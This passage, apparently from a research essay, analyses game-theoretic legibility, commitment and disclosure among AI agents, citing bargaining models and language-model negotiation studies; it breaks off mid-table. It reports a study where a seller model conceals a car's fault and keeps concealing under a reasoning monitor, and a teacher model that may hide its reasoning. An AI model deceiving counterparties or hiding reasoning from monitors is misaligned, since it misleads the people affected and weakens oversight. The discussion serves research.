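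If the buyer's agent has a binding rule to refuse any price above a tenth of v, and the seller can read both v and the rule, the seller charges v/10 because any higher price would lose the sale. The seller then averages 0.05 and the buyer averages 0.45. The table also includes two cases in which the seller can read less.

| What the seller can read | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
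|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The value v | v | 0 | 0.5 |
| v and a rule to refuse more than v/10 | v/10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only a rule to refuse more than 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.09 |
| Only the band that v falls in | bottom of the band | 0.167 | 0.333 |

A buyer can get most of the benefit of a visible rule without revealing its value, v. If the seller sees only a fixed price cap of 0.1, it charges 0.1, and the buyer refuses only when v is below 0.1.

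In the last row, the agent can prove that v lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on, but nothing more exact. The seller's best price in each band is the lowest value, because a higher price would lose more in sales than it gained on the remaining ones. Every buyer then buys, and both sides do better than when the seller sees nothing. So being slightly legible can benefit the agent even without a commitment, provided it can avoid revealing more.

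Suppose a buyer can prove its value, v, only by revealing it exactly, and the seller charges 1, the highest possible value, to anyone who offers no proof. The seller can charge v to a buyer who proves it, so buyers gain nothing whether or not they reveal their value. *From Design to Disclosure* notes that, in some equilibria, being able to prove something can leave a buyer worse off than having no proof to give.

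### Binding oneself in public

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this use of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Even when both sides know the range of prices that each would accept, the range doesn't settle the price, because at any price inside it at least one side would have conceded more. One side can settle the price by giving up its own freedom to concede. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling repeats the book's claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

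People find it difficult to bind themselves convincingly, because they can usually change their minds and the other side knows it. A program with attestation can do so more convincingly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment "dual-use", and the price example shows one reason why. By committing to its rule, the buyer takes four fifths of what the seller would have earned from an opaque buyer.

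Some commitments help both sides. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player who judges each move by the worst reply the opponent might make, and so avoids a move that would benefit both players. When the opponent truthfully reveals which reply it will make, the cautious player makes that move, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

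A commitment doesn't change the behavior of a rival that doesn't read it. A seller that reads nothing charges 1/2, and a buyer with the one-tenth rule has to refuse, so both get 0. If a share r of sellers read both v and the rule, and the rest read nothing, the committed buyer averages 0.45r. An opaque buyer, which gives sellers nothing to read, averages 0.125, so a buyer gains from the rule only if r is above about 28%.

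A seller can exploit this by showing, before the buyer picks a rule, that it will never look. The buyer then has no reason to adopt a rule, and the seller earns 0.25 instead of 0.05. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a related result for simple communication games in which the receiver of a message chooses between two actions. By limiting what it sees, the receiver can do as well as if it had committed in advance to how it would respond.

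The seller would most like to read v but not the rule, so the order in which the two sides commit matters. If both commit at the same moment to taking nine tenths, they make no deal. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players whose attempts to commit often fail. As both players' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains. The buyer's 0.45 therefore depends on the seller having no commitment of its own. It also depends on the seller preferring any positive price to none, and selection in the Ultimatum game need not favour such sellers.

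Small errors in reading can also undo a commitment. In one of the simulation games described earlier, an agent gets 2 by letting the reader see it play right, because the reader then plays up. If the reader occasionally misreads the agent but is sure it has chosen right, the reader will treat a reading of "left" as an error and still play up. The agent could then switch to left and get 3, so the reader has no good reason to be sure. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise of this kind removes the advantage of moving first when players don't randomise. This problem is more serious for a reader guessing at a network's behaviour from its weights than for one comparing the fingerprint of a program it already understands.

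An agent may also have commitment power that its rivals can't see. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) models a borrower who offers a lender an interest rate. The lender decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or defaults. After a default, a court seizes the borrower's assets, so a borrower with more assets can make more credible promises. A borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50% interest, which attracts a loan of 0.5 and leaves the borrower a gain of 0.25. A borrower known to have 0.24 can credibly offer only 20% and gains 0.16.

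If lenders can't see the assets and think some borrowers have only 0.24, every borrower gains 0.16. A strong borrower can't stand out by offering more interest, because a weak one would make the same offer and then default. Li proved that hidden commitment power brings no benefit in a broad class of such contracts, under a standard assumption about how people interpret unexpected offers. An AI agent that will keep its word but can't show it would likewise get the terms suited to the least reliable agent its rival thinks it might be facing.

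### Disclosure with conditions attached

An agent could show its limit only to rivals that have bound themselves not to exploit it. In the price example, the buyer might reveal v only to a seller whose program must charge 60% of v. The buyer would then average 0.2 and the seller 0.3, so both would do better than when the buyer hides v.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) works out the limits of this idea. Each player in its model has private information that it can prove but not fake. All players agree beforehand on how likely each possibility is. Each submits a device that reads the other players' devices and determines whom the player informs and how it acts. The players can also use a random signal that they all trust.

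Their example concerns two countries on the brink of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. To illustrate with numbers, suppose each side loses 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting, whoever wins, and country 2 wins 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8, but a strong country 2 fights and country 1 expects only 0.2. The low offer is better for country 1 if it thinks the chance that country 2 is weak is more than one third. If country 2 turns out to be strong, that offer leads to a war in which the two sides together lose a fifth of the territory's value.

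Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences, and country 1 could attack there. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and war follows. With conditional devices, country 2 can admit inspectors on the condition that country 1's device already rules out that attack and offers an acceptable split.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its floor, which is what the player could secure if the others shared their information only among themselves and punished that player. These outcomes include every efficient one, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Forges's earlier result, for players who could commit but not prove anything, had to exclude any outcome that gave a player a reason to lie about its information. In bargaining,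 that restriction can rule out every efficient outcome.

The devices in this proof cooperate only with particular other devices, much as Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with its own text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extended Oesterheld's simulating program so that it discloses its information and cooperates if the others do the same. A player who submits a different program gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game and ε is again the small probability of acting without checking. For ε = 0.01, this limit is about 2% of u.

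In practice, an agent's private information may sit in the same code as its decision rule, so a rival that reads the code to check the rule also learns the agent's bargaining limit, without having promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that releases only what their rules allow. The agents must also aim for the same one of many possible outcomes, and agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the model as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets.

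### Language models that know the other side's limit

AI agents already bargain for people. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade for about 70 people for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial and tests how ten models bargain when they can see more or less about each other.

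In their shortest bargaining game, which closely resembles the price example, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses. Reading the other side's limit helped mainly when the reader also named the price. When the seller named it, telling the seller the buyer's exact value raised its average gain in all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed. With exact figures visible to both sides, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains in the deals they made, up from 68.8%. When the buyer named the price, giving the exact figures to the seller alone left sellers no better off in nine of the ten models.

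Longer talks weakened the effect for most models. With six messages and exact figures visible to both sides, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 74.5%, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7%.

In a different format, knowing the other side's limit was a handicap. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had both sides name prices at the same time for up to six rounds and closed the deal at the midpoint once the offers crossed. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A side that knew the other's limit, while its own stayed hidden, got only 28 to 42% of the gains. The uninformed side opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side gradually moved towards it.

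Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Telling the seller which terms mattered most to the buyer made the buyer better off and the seller worse off. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but the seller used them to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return.

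Relying on this weakness would be risky. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer that knows the seller's limit. Its share of the gains rose by 34 to 37 percentage points. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same training raised its share by only 10 to 14 points. Part of that difference may be because the buyer had trained in the informed setting, but the experiment shows that a modest amount of training can enable a model to exploit information it previously failed to use.

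Exposing its reasoning can hurt an agent as much as exposing its bargaining limit. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) told a seller to hide a used car's failing transmission, while a small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any concealment. In one pairing of models, the share of buyers who walked away rose from about 8% to 41%. It reached 56% when the seller knew about the monitor, because the seller mostly kept concealing the fault. This harm falls on agents with something to hide, and an honest seller of a sound car might welcome the monitor.

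When both sides are open, their total gain can rise or fall. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each of whom submitted one price. When everyone could see everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more and buyers run by most models offered less, so many profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, against 94.6% when they saw only how the participants ranked. Exact values helped when the difficulty was finding a good trade. In exchanges involving ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models gained more in total with exact values than with rankings. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that showing two agents each other's full project needs cut serious misunderstandings from 37.5% of cases to 1%.

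These results fit the price example fairly well. With rankings, as with the bands in the table, agents can often find a deal without either side learning how much the other would concede.

An opaque agent may not keep its limit secret for long. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a trained seller that opened at $34.99 with three buyers and watched how they responded. One jumped from $10.45 to $18, so the seller concentrated on that buyer and eventually took 84.7% of the available gains, compared with 1.5% for an untrained seller. This is a single illustrative negotiation, but it shows how an agent's offers can reveal its limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding calibrated randomness to those offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made an observer's guesses about private limits 43 to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of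 negotiations still succeeded. Showing a limit therefore gives a rival only the information it would not have worked out from the agent's behaviour.

### Copying what an agent can do

A rival may also read an agent to learn its skills. If the agent's weights are public, as those of Mistral Large 4 are, the rival can run a copy. If not, the rival can train its own model on the agent's outputs, a method called distillation. Distillation works better when the outputs include the reasoning behind each answer, so developers have a commercial reason to hide that reasoning.

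When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and named competitive advantage among its reasons. It also wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, so it preferred not to train the model to make that reasoning presentable. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) presents a way to prompt such models to write out reasoning that users can see, and examines whether someone copying the model can learn from it.

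Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contains the largest publicly described case of copying. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic calls this method, distillation, legitimate in itself, since laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects that these companies did it without permission.

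*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, targeted Claude's reasoning. More than 13 million came from MiniMax and targeted programming and the use of software tools. Much of what the copiers wanted was therefore work that any paying customer can see. An agent has to show customers the work it sells, so making its reasoning legible loses it only what a copier learns beyond what the work already reveals.

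*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a copier gains from seeing an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, using agents that carry out tasks on websites. A student model trained on a stronger model's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 33.6% for a student trained on the actions alone. Students trained on shortened reasoning did worse than the one trained on none. They completed 31.0% of the tasks when each piece of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters and 26.8% when it was cut off after 250, apparently because they had learned to stop reasoning partway through.

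Showing only a summary of its reasoning may also protect an agent from being copied. When the teacher had a larger budget for thinking, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student's score fell to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that the teacher hid more of its thinking and wrote down only the conclusions. But anyone trying to check the agent would also be unable to see the hidden reasoning.

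Hiding its reasoning protects an agent less than the website experiment suggests, because a copier can partly replace that reasoning by having another model invent a plausible version that fits the visible answers. According to *TraceForge* (2026), an earlier method of this kind taught student models better than answers alone did, and sometimes better than the original reasoning, though it worked less well for programming. *TraceForge* develops the idea with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

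Another defence is to alter the reasoning before showing it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares original and altered solutions to mathematics problems. One method usually kept the full logical structure but removed most of the hesitation, backtracking and repetition. A reader could still check such a solution, and might find it easier to check. However, a copier can adapt by choosing which examples to learn from, and the adaptive student model in these tests favoured clean examples over faulty ones.

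### From companies to agents

A single negotiation gives a rival very little to copy from. The evidence on copying comes from companies and research groups that collected outputs in bulk. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), for instance, trains student models on public collections of roughly 17,000 and 114,000 examples. An agent that showed its reasoning to rivals in 100 encounters a day would take almost six months to reveal 17,000 examples, and the rivals would have to pool them.

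Other kinds of access give away more. Many agents built on language models get part of their skill from written instructions and small programs, which a rival that can read them can use immediately, without training anything. A rival that obtains the weights doesn't need examples to train on. The evidence from companies therefore probably overstates the danger of showing reasoning in a single deal and understates the danger of full access.

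The harm also depends on what the rival copies. A company loses customers when a competitor acquires its skills. But if a rival copies DupocBot's decision rule, the original DupocBot gains, because it meets one more agent that will cooperate with it.

Rivals that copy an agent's working skills are more likely to hurt it, even if its own earnings stay the same. Under replicator dynamics, a type's growth rate depends on how far its payoff exceeds the average. Suppose a legible type earns 1.2 and the average is 1.0. If rivals copy its methods and raise the average to 1.1, its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and it grows half as fast although it earns as much as before. An opaque rival can copy these methods without revealing its own.

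## Selection when showing and reading both cost something

The estimates so far include only what the legible agent loses by being legible, and they take the share of conditional cooperators as given. But reading other agents also takes effort, and readers, like Alice with Bobble's AI, have little reason to keep checking once most agents are trustworthy. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s using mathematical models of selection, mostly with people in mind.

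### A visible conscience

Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush when you lie can be a great advantage when others have to trust you. Frank's model contains honest people, who never cheat a partner, and dishonest people, who always do. Everyone has a visible sign, such as a tone of voice, whose strength depends partly on honesty and partly on chance.

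鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, works through the model with numbers. Two honest partners in a joint venture earn 3 each. A cheat earns 4 and leaves an honest partner with 1, and two cheats earn 2 each. Partners can also choose a limited venture that rules out cheating and pays each 2. The strength of the sign follows a bell curve centred on 3 for honest people and on 2 for dishonest ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and stop two standard deviations from the centre, so anyone with a sign above 4 must be honest. Everyone wants a partner with a strong sign, so people pair with others whose signs are about as strong as their own.

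If reading signs is free and almost everyone is dishonest, the 14% of honest people with signs above 4 pair up and earn 3, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people therefore average 2.14 and dishonest people 2, so honesty spreads. If almost everyone is honest, people trust any partner with a sign above 1, and the 86% of dishonest people with such signs earn 4. Dishonest people then average 3.72 and honest people 3, so dishonesty spreads. The population settles at a mixture of the two types.

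Now suppose that reading signs takes 0.25 points off the reader's payoff. Someone who reads them and finds a partner who is certainly honest earns 2.75 points. When more than 87.5% of people are honest, trusting a random partner earns more than that, so nobody reads signs, and cheats prosper. As the honest share falls, reading becomes worthwhile again. In this example the population settles with between 48% and 62% honest. If reading took off more than 1 point, which is all that an honest venture earns over a limited one, nobody would ever read signs and honesty could not get started.

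All of this works only if dishonest people can't copy the sign perfectly. 鵜野 gives the example of the viceroy butterfly, which imitates the wing pattern of the poisonous monarch without storing any poison. The two can coexist because the imitation is imperfect and predators need a lot of effort to tell them apart.

### Preferences that everyone can see

Güth and Yaari began a related body of work on the evolution of preferences in 1992. Agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on the payoffs they earn, which can differ from what they prefer.

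In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, but otherwise want the highest payoff. In a population of defectors, it sees that its opponents prefer to defect, so it defects too and gets 0, as they do. When it meets another agent of its own type, both can cooperate and get 2, so the type spreads. The agent gives up the payoff of 3 it would get by exploiting its partner, but the partner cooperates only because it can see that preference. If preferences were hidden, a selfish agent could pass for a cooperative one and collect the 3.

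Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that only efficient outcomes can be stable when agents are sufficiently likely to see each other's preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual cooperation. But this result assumes that agents can show and observe preferences without using any resources. Rtischev (2016), in *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents*, calls this assumption the theory's Achilles' heel and models both activities as using resources.

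### Paying to show and paying to read

Rtischev's model has two separate populations, leaders and responders. In each encounter a random leader acts first, and a random responder sees the action and replies. A leader is either a reader or blind, and a responder is either legible or opaque. Being a reader lowers a leader's payoff by μ in every encounter, and being legible lowers a responder's by τ, even when the other side makes no use of the ability. A reader can tell whether a responder is opaque and, if it isn't, sees exactly how it will reply to each possible action. Blind leaders act on whatever assumption they have inherited. Each population evolves by replicator dynamics.

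The two kinds of responder that matter most are opportunists and committed responders. An opportunist always makes the reply that gives it the highest payoff at that moment. A committed responder follows the rule that would give it the highest payoff if every leader read the rule and acted accordingly. Opaque responders gain nothing from commitments that nobody can see, so selection turns them all into opportunists.

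In the only stable uniform population, every leader is blind and expects opportunism, and every responder is an opaque opportunist. A leader that started reading would spend resources for no benefit because no responder is legible, and so would a responder that made itself legible, because no leader reads.

No other uniform population is stable. If all leaders read, responders that are committed and legible do best and take over, because the benefit of commitment exceeds τ. But once every responder is committed, a blind leader that assumes commitment acts as a reader would and saves μ, so blind leaders spread. If instead all responders are legible and follow the same rule, blind leaders that assume this rule also save μ and take over. Once no leader reads, an opaque opportunist saves τ and can ignore the rule whenever doing so benefits it, so opportunists spread.

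### The mixed state in the Trust game

Leaders and responders of different types can also coexist. In the Trust game, a leader has a resource of 10 and can hand any part of it to a responder, whose work triples its value. The responder then returns as much as it likes. An opportunist returns nothing. A committed responder returns nothing unless the leader hands over all 10, in which case it returns 11, leaving the leader 1 better off than if it had kept the resource. Reading and being legible each reduce the payoff of the player doing it by 0.5.

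The mixed state contains blind leaders that trust everybody and readers that trust only committed responders. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Opaque opportunist | Legible, committed responder |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, trusting leader | 0, 30 | 11, 18.5 |
| Reader | 9.5, 0 | 10.5, 18.5 |

Let m be the share of leaders that read and t the share of responders that are legible. Each share stays constant when the two types in that population earn the same payoff.

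- Opaque responders average 30(1 − m), because readers give them nothing. Legible responders always get 18.5. The two are equal when m = 11.5/30, or about 38%.
- Blind leaders average 11t, and readers average 10.5t + 9.5(1 − t). The two are equal when t = 0.95.

The same reasoning gives general formulas. Let V be what an opportunist earns from a leader that trusts it, N what it earns from a leader that doesn't, and K what a committed responder earns before paying τ. Let L be what a leader loses by trusting an opportunist when it could have protected itself. Then

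m = (V − K + τ)/(V − N) and t = 1 − μ/L.

The cost of being legible therefore changes the share of readers, and the cost of reading changes the share of legible responders. If the cost of being legible doubles to 1, the share of readers rises from 38% to 40%, and the share of legible responders stays at 95%. If the cost of reading falls to 0.1, the share of legible responders rises to 99%, and the share of readers doesn't change. Readers must be just common enough to cancel the advantage of being an opaque opportunist, which includes saving τ, and legible responders must be just common enough that the gain from reading only just covers μ. A designer who lowers the cost of legibility therefore raises the payoff of legible agents but does not make them more common in the mixed state.

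The two costs also have very different limits. At the mixed state, leaders average 11(1 − μ/10), while a leader that never hands anything over gets 10, so leaders stop trusting anyone if reading costs more than about 0.91. A responder can still benefit from being legible at a cost of almost 19, because a leader's trust is worth that much to it, although nearly every leader would then have to read. In this game, a way of making agents legible might therefore survive even if it costs responders a lot, provided that reading costs leaders little.

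Rtischev assumes that showing a rule lowers a responder's payoff more than hiding it does. If hiding lowered the payoff more, every responder would be legible, but not all would be trustworthy, because a perfectly legible opportunist can still cheat leaders that don't read its rule.

### Cycles around the mixed state

Although neither side has a reason to change at the mixed state, the population does not return there after a disturbance. With these payoffs, the replicator equations are

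rate of change of m = m(1 − m)[10(1 − t) − 0.5]

rate of change of t = t(1 − t)[30m − 11.5].

When more than 38% of leaders read, opportunists earn less than committed responders, so the legible share rises. Once it passes 95%, leaders who read earn less than those who don't, and the share of readers falls. When that share drops below 38%, opportunists become more common. This eventually brings the legible share below 95%, the share of readers rises again, and the cycle repeats. In these equations the cycles neither shrink nor grow, and the two shares average 38% and 95% over time.

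A population that starts far from the mixed state goes through phases in which readers almost disappear. In a small population, chance could eliminate them during such a phase. Opportunists would then spread, leaders that never trust anyone would replace the trusting ones, and the population would end up in the uniform opaque state.

It would be hard for an opaque population to become legible again. Rtischev found another equilibrium, an unstable one, at which leaders who don't read expect opportunism. In the Trust game, these leaders keep their 10. If a share t of responders is legible, a reader averages 10.5t + 9.5(1 − t), which is more than 10 only if t is over half. An opaque responder gets 0. If a share m of leaders read, a legible responder earns 19m − 0.5, which is more than 0 if m is over 2.6%. Both shares grow when both are above these levels and shrink when both are below. A few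 legible agents therefore can't take over an opaque population, even if a larger number would prosper.

For readers, the critical share of legible responders is the cost of reading divided by the 1 point that a leader gains from a committed responder. If committed responders returned 12 instead of 11, the critical share would fall from a half to a quarter. Returning more makes it easier for legible agents to become established, but each of them keeps less.

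### Who gains from commitment

In the Ultimatum game, a leader offers a responder part of a resource worth 10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Opportunistic responders accept any offer of at least 1, while committed responders refuse anything below 9. With both costs again at 0.5, the mixed state has 6% readers and 94% legible responders. The table compares average payoffs in the two games.

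| | Trust, all opaque | Trust, mixed | Ultimatum, all opaque | Ultimatum, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 10 | 10.45 | 9 | 1 |
| Responders | 0 | 18.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Total | 10 | 28.95 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the Trust game, both sides gain from legibility, though responders get nearly all the gain. In the Ultimatum game, where the players only divide a fixed resource, legibility reduces the total payoff by 0.5 and moves most of the resource from leaders to responders. Leaders would be better off if none of them could read, but selection does not remove the readers, because a reader that meets an opportunist knows it can offer 1 and keep 9.

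Such a small number of readers is enough in the Ultimatum game because opportunists gain little there. Blind leaders offer 9 to everybody, and both types of responder accept, so an opaque responder saves only the 0.5 that legibility costs. In the Trust game, an opaque responder saves the same 0.5 and also keeps the 11 that a committed responder would have returned.

A stubborn leader that still offered 1 would average only 0.56 in the mixed state, since 94% of responders would refuse, so selection there favours leaders that give in. But commitment is harder to establish. A committed responder loses the deal whenever a blind leader offers 1, so legible responders do better than opaque ones only once more than a sixth of leaders read, compared with 2.6% in the Trust game. The buyer with a firm price limit had the same problem when too few sellers read it.

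### Minds that deceive

A legible responder in these games always shows its true rule. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) allows deception. Its agents differ in their preferences and level of mental sophistication. The lowest level is free, and each higher level costs more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about the deceiver's next move. If it fails, or if both agents are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium based on those preferences.

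In a population at the lowest level of sophistication, agents can cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against anyone they can see is untrustworthy. A more sophisticated mind deceives them with probability q, but its sophistication reduces its payoff by k. Before that reduction, it gets 3 when the deception works and at most 2 when it doesn't, so it averages at most 2 + q − k. The cooperators get 2, so they are safe from invasion if k/q is at least 1 for every higher level. Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of k/q the effective cost of deception. If k is 0.3, a mind that succeeds one time in five has a ratio of 1.5 and cannot invade, but one that succeeds two times in five has a ratio of 0.75 and could.

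Heller and Mohlin proved a general version for games in which no two outcomes give exactly the same payoffs and players have some way to punish. An outcome can be stable only if it gives the highest possible total payoff and the gain from deviating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. In the stable state, all agents have the lowest cognitive level and nobody deceives. If the effective cost of deception is too low, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state. They conjecture that such a population cycles between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of several levels coexist and the outcomes are inefficient.

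Mutual defection is never stable in Heller and Mohlin's main model, whereas the opaque population in Rtischev's model is stable. The difference arises because two agents of equal sophistication in Heller and Mohlin's model always see each other's preferences without spending resources to do so. Newcomers in a population of defectors can therefore recognise and cooperate with one another while treating everyone else as before. No agent can choose to be opaque to its equals, and no agent spends resources to be legible.

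These results require agents that escape deception to see each other's preferences with certainty. If the probability is any lower, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stops being stable, however much agents must give up to deceive. In Frank's model, honest people survived even when the signs of honesty were quite noisy, but they could also choose their partners, and Frank allowed only two types of person. Heller and Mohlin require a stable population to withstand agents with any preferences, and they suggest that a less demanding definition of stability may be needed here.

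They also extend the model to preferences that depend on the opponent's type, bringing it closer to programs such as DupocBot. A population may then give up some of its payoff for sophistication as a defence. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma yields 2 points, against a floor of 0, so agents could spend almost 2 points per encounter on minds that are hard to deceive and still sustain cooperation.

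In zero-sum games, sophistication can be pure waste. In one example, agents play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Having a more sophisticated mind subtracts 1 from an agent's payoff, but a sophisticated agent always deceives and beats a simple one. If 10% of agents are simple, both types average −0.9, whereas everyone would average 0 if all were simple and played at random. The mixed population is still stable because no agent would do better by switching type.

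### Can strategies be completely visible?

Some critics object that complete transparency is self-contradictory. Wärneryd (1997), in *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, raised this objection to the claim that conditional cooperators could succeed by identifying each other's strategies, and Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, gives the proof.

Suppose both players see each other's complete strategies before they act. A strategy must then give an action for every strategy the opponent could have. If there are only two strategies, there are four ways to respond to them, since a player can cooperate or defect against each. Those four are strategies too, so a complete strategy has to respond to all four, which can be done in 16 ways, and the list of strategies keeps growing like this without end.

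Even an infinite set of strategies cannot contain every possible strategy. For any set, we can define a new strategy that, against each strategy s in the set, does the opposite of what s does against itself. The new strategy differs from every s in how it acts against s, so it is not in the set. Georg Cantor used this kind of argument to show that some infinities are larger than others.

Program games avoid the contradiction because they include only strategies that someone can write as a program. A program can attempt the troublesome strategy by simulating its opponent playing against a copy of itself and then doing the opposite. But when it is given its own text, it has to simulate itself doing the same thing and never finishes, so it has no action in the case that would produce the contradiction. Rtischev's model has no such circularity, because only leaders read rules and responders react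 only to what leaders do.

Wärneryd offers a different remedy, in which each player sees only which class the opponent's strategy belongs to. With two classes, a strategy specifies whether to cooperate or defect against each class, so there are four strategies. Suppose class 1 contains only the strategy "cooperate with class 1, defect against class 2", and class 2 contains the other three. Two players using the class 1 strategy cooperate with each other. If one switches, its new strategy is in class 2, so the other defects against it. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

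It remains an equilibrium if class 1 also contains the strategy that always cooperates. A conditional cooperator therefore only has to know what the opponent plans to do to a cooperator, and doesn't have to recognise exact copies of itself. Wärneryd shows that with more classes, equilibrium payoffs can get arbitrarily close to any achievable payoffs above the players' floors, much as Tennenholtz did with programs. So partial transparency can support nearly all the outcomes that complete transparency seemed to make possible.

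Wärneryd also doubted that selection would produce honest signs. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than they did. This is a serious objection to signs such as Frank's example of blushing, and his answer depends on imitation being imperfect. The objection has less force against a program that discloses its decision rule with attestation, because the rival checks the rule itself rather than a sign that tends to accompany it.

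### Fakes and choice of partner

Rtischev acknowledges that responders in the model can show their true rule or nothing, but never a false one. The Trust game allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a responder can pretend to be committed for φ points, and a reader catches the pretence with probability d and then refuses to trust it. With 38% of leaders reading, a faker averages 30 − 11.5d − φ, compared with 18.5 for everyone else. Faking therefore pays when

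φ < 11.5(1 − d).

If a false display costs 0.5, the same as a real one, readers have to catch about 96% of fakes to keep them from spreading. If readers catch only half, a false display must cost at least 5.75. Attestation and proofs can help by making fakes easier to catch or more costly to produce.

Random matching probably biases the results the other way, against legible agents. A new reader in an opaque population does badly because it mostly meets opportunists. If it could seek out legible responders, as Frank's honest people seek out strong signs, it would only need to find them in more than half of its encounters, however rare they were. A legible responder would need to meet a reader in only 2.6% of its encounters. A small group of agents that could find one another could therefore get started in conditions where, in the model, random matching would make them die out. Searching for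 partners would also reduce their payoffs, which would raise these thresholds.

Rtischev also lets only responders commit. A leader that could visibly refuse to offer more than half might change the outcome of the Ultimatum game a good deal. And each population plays a single game, so a responder needs only one rule. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* models agents that play many games and are penalized for complicated strategies. In one game, the penalty favours an agent that always takes the same action. Across many games, if the penalty for adjusting to each one separately is large enough, selection can instead favour an agent that applies one set of preferences to all of them. A reader that understood those preferences could use that knowledge in every game without inspecting the agent again.

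## Which programs spread when programs can read each other

Rtischev's model specifies in advance which agents are legible and which ones read others. With actual programs, both depend on the code. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for 21 programs. Each program played every other program once and received its opponent's source code before choosing a move. The top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, though the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

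Programs that understand other programs are hard to write, and reading a program that moves at random reveals only the probability of each move. A single tournament is also a poor guide to which programs will spread, because a program can win it by taking points from easily exploited opponents, and selection makes those opponents rare.

### Eight programs, a thousand populations

Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs, some from the LessWrong tournament. The last two columns of the table give each program's payoffs against CooperateBot and DupocBot.

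| Program | Rule | Against CooperateBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 3 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
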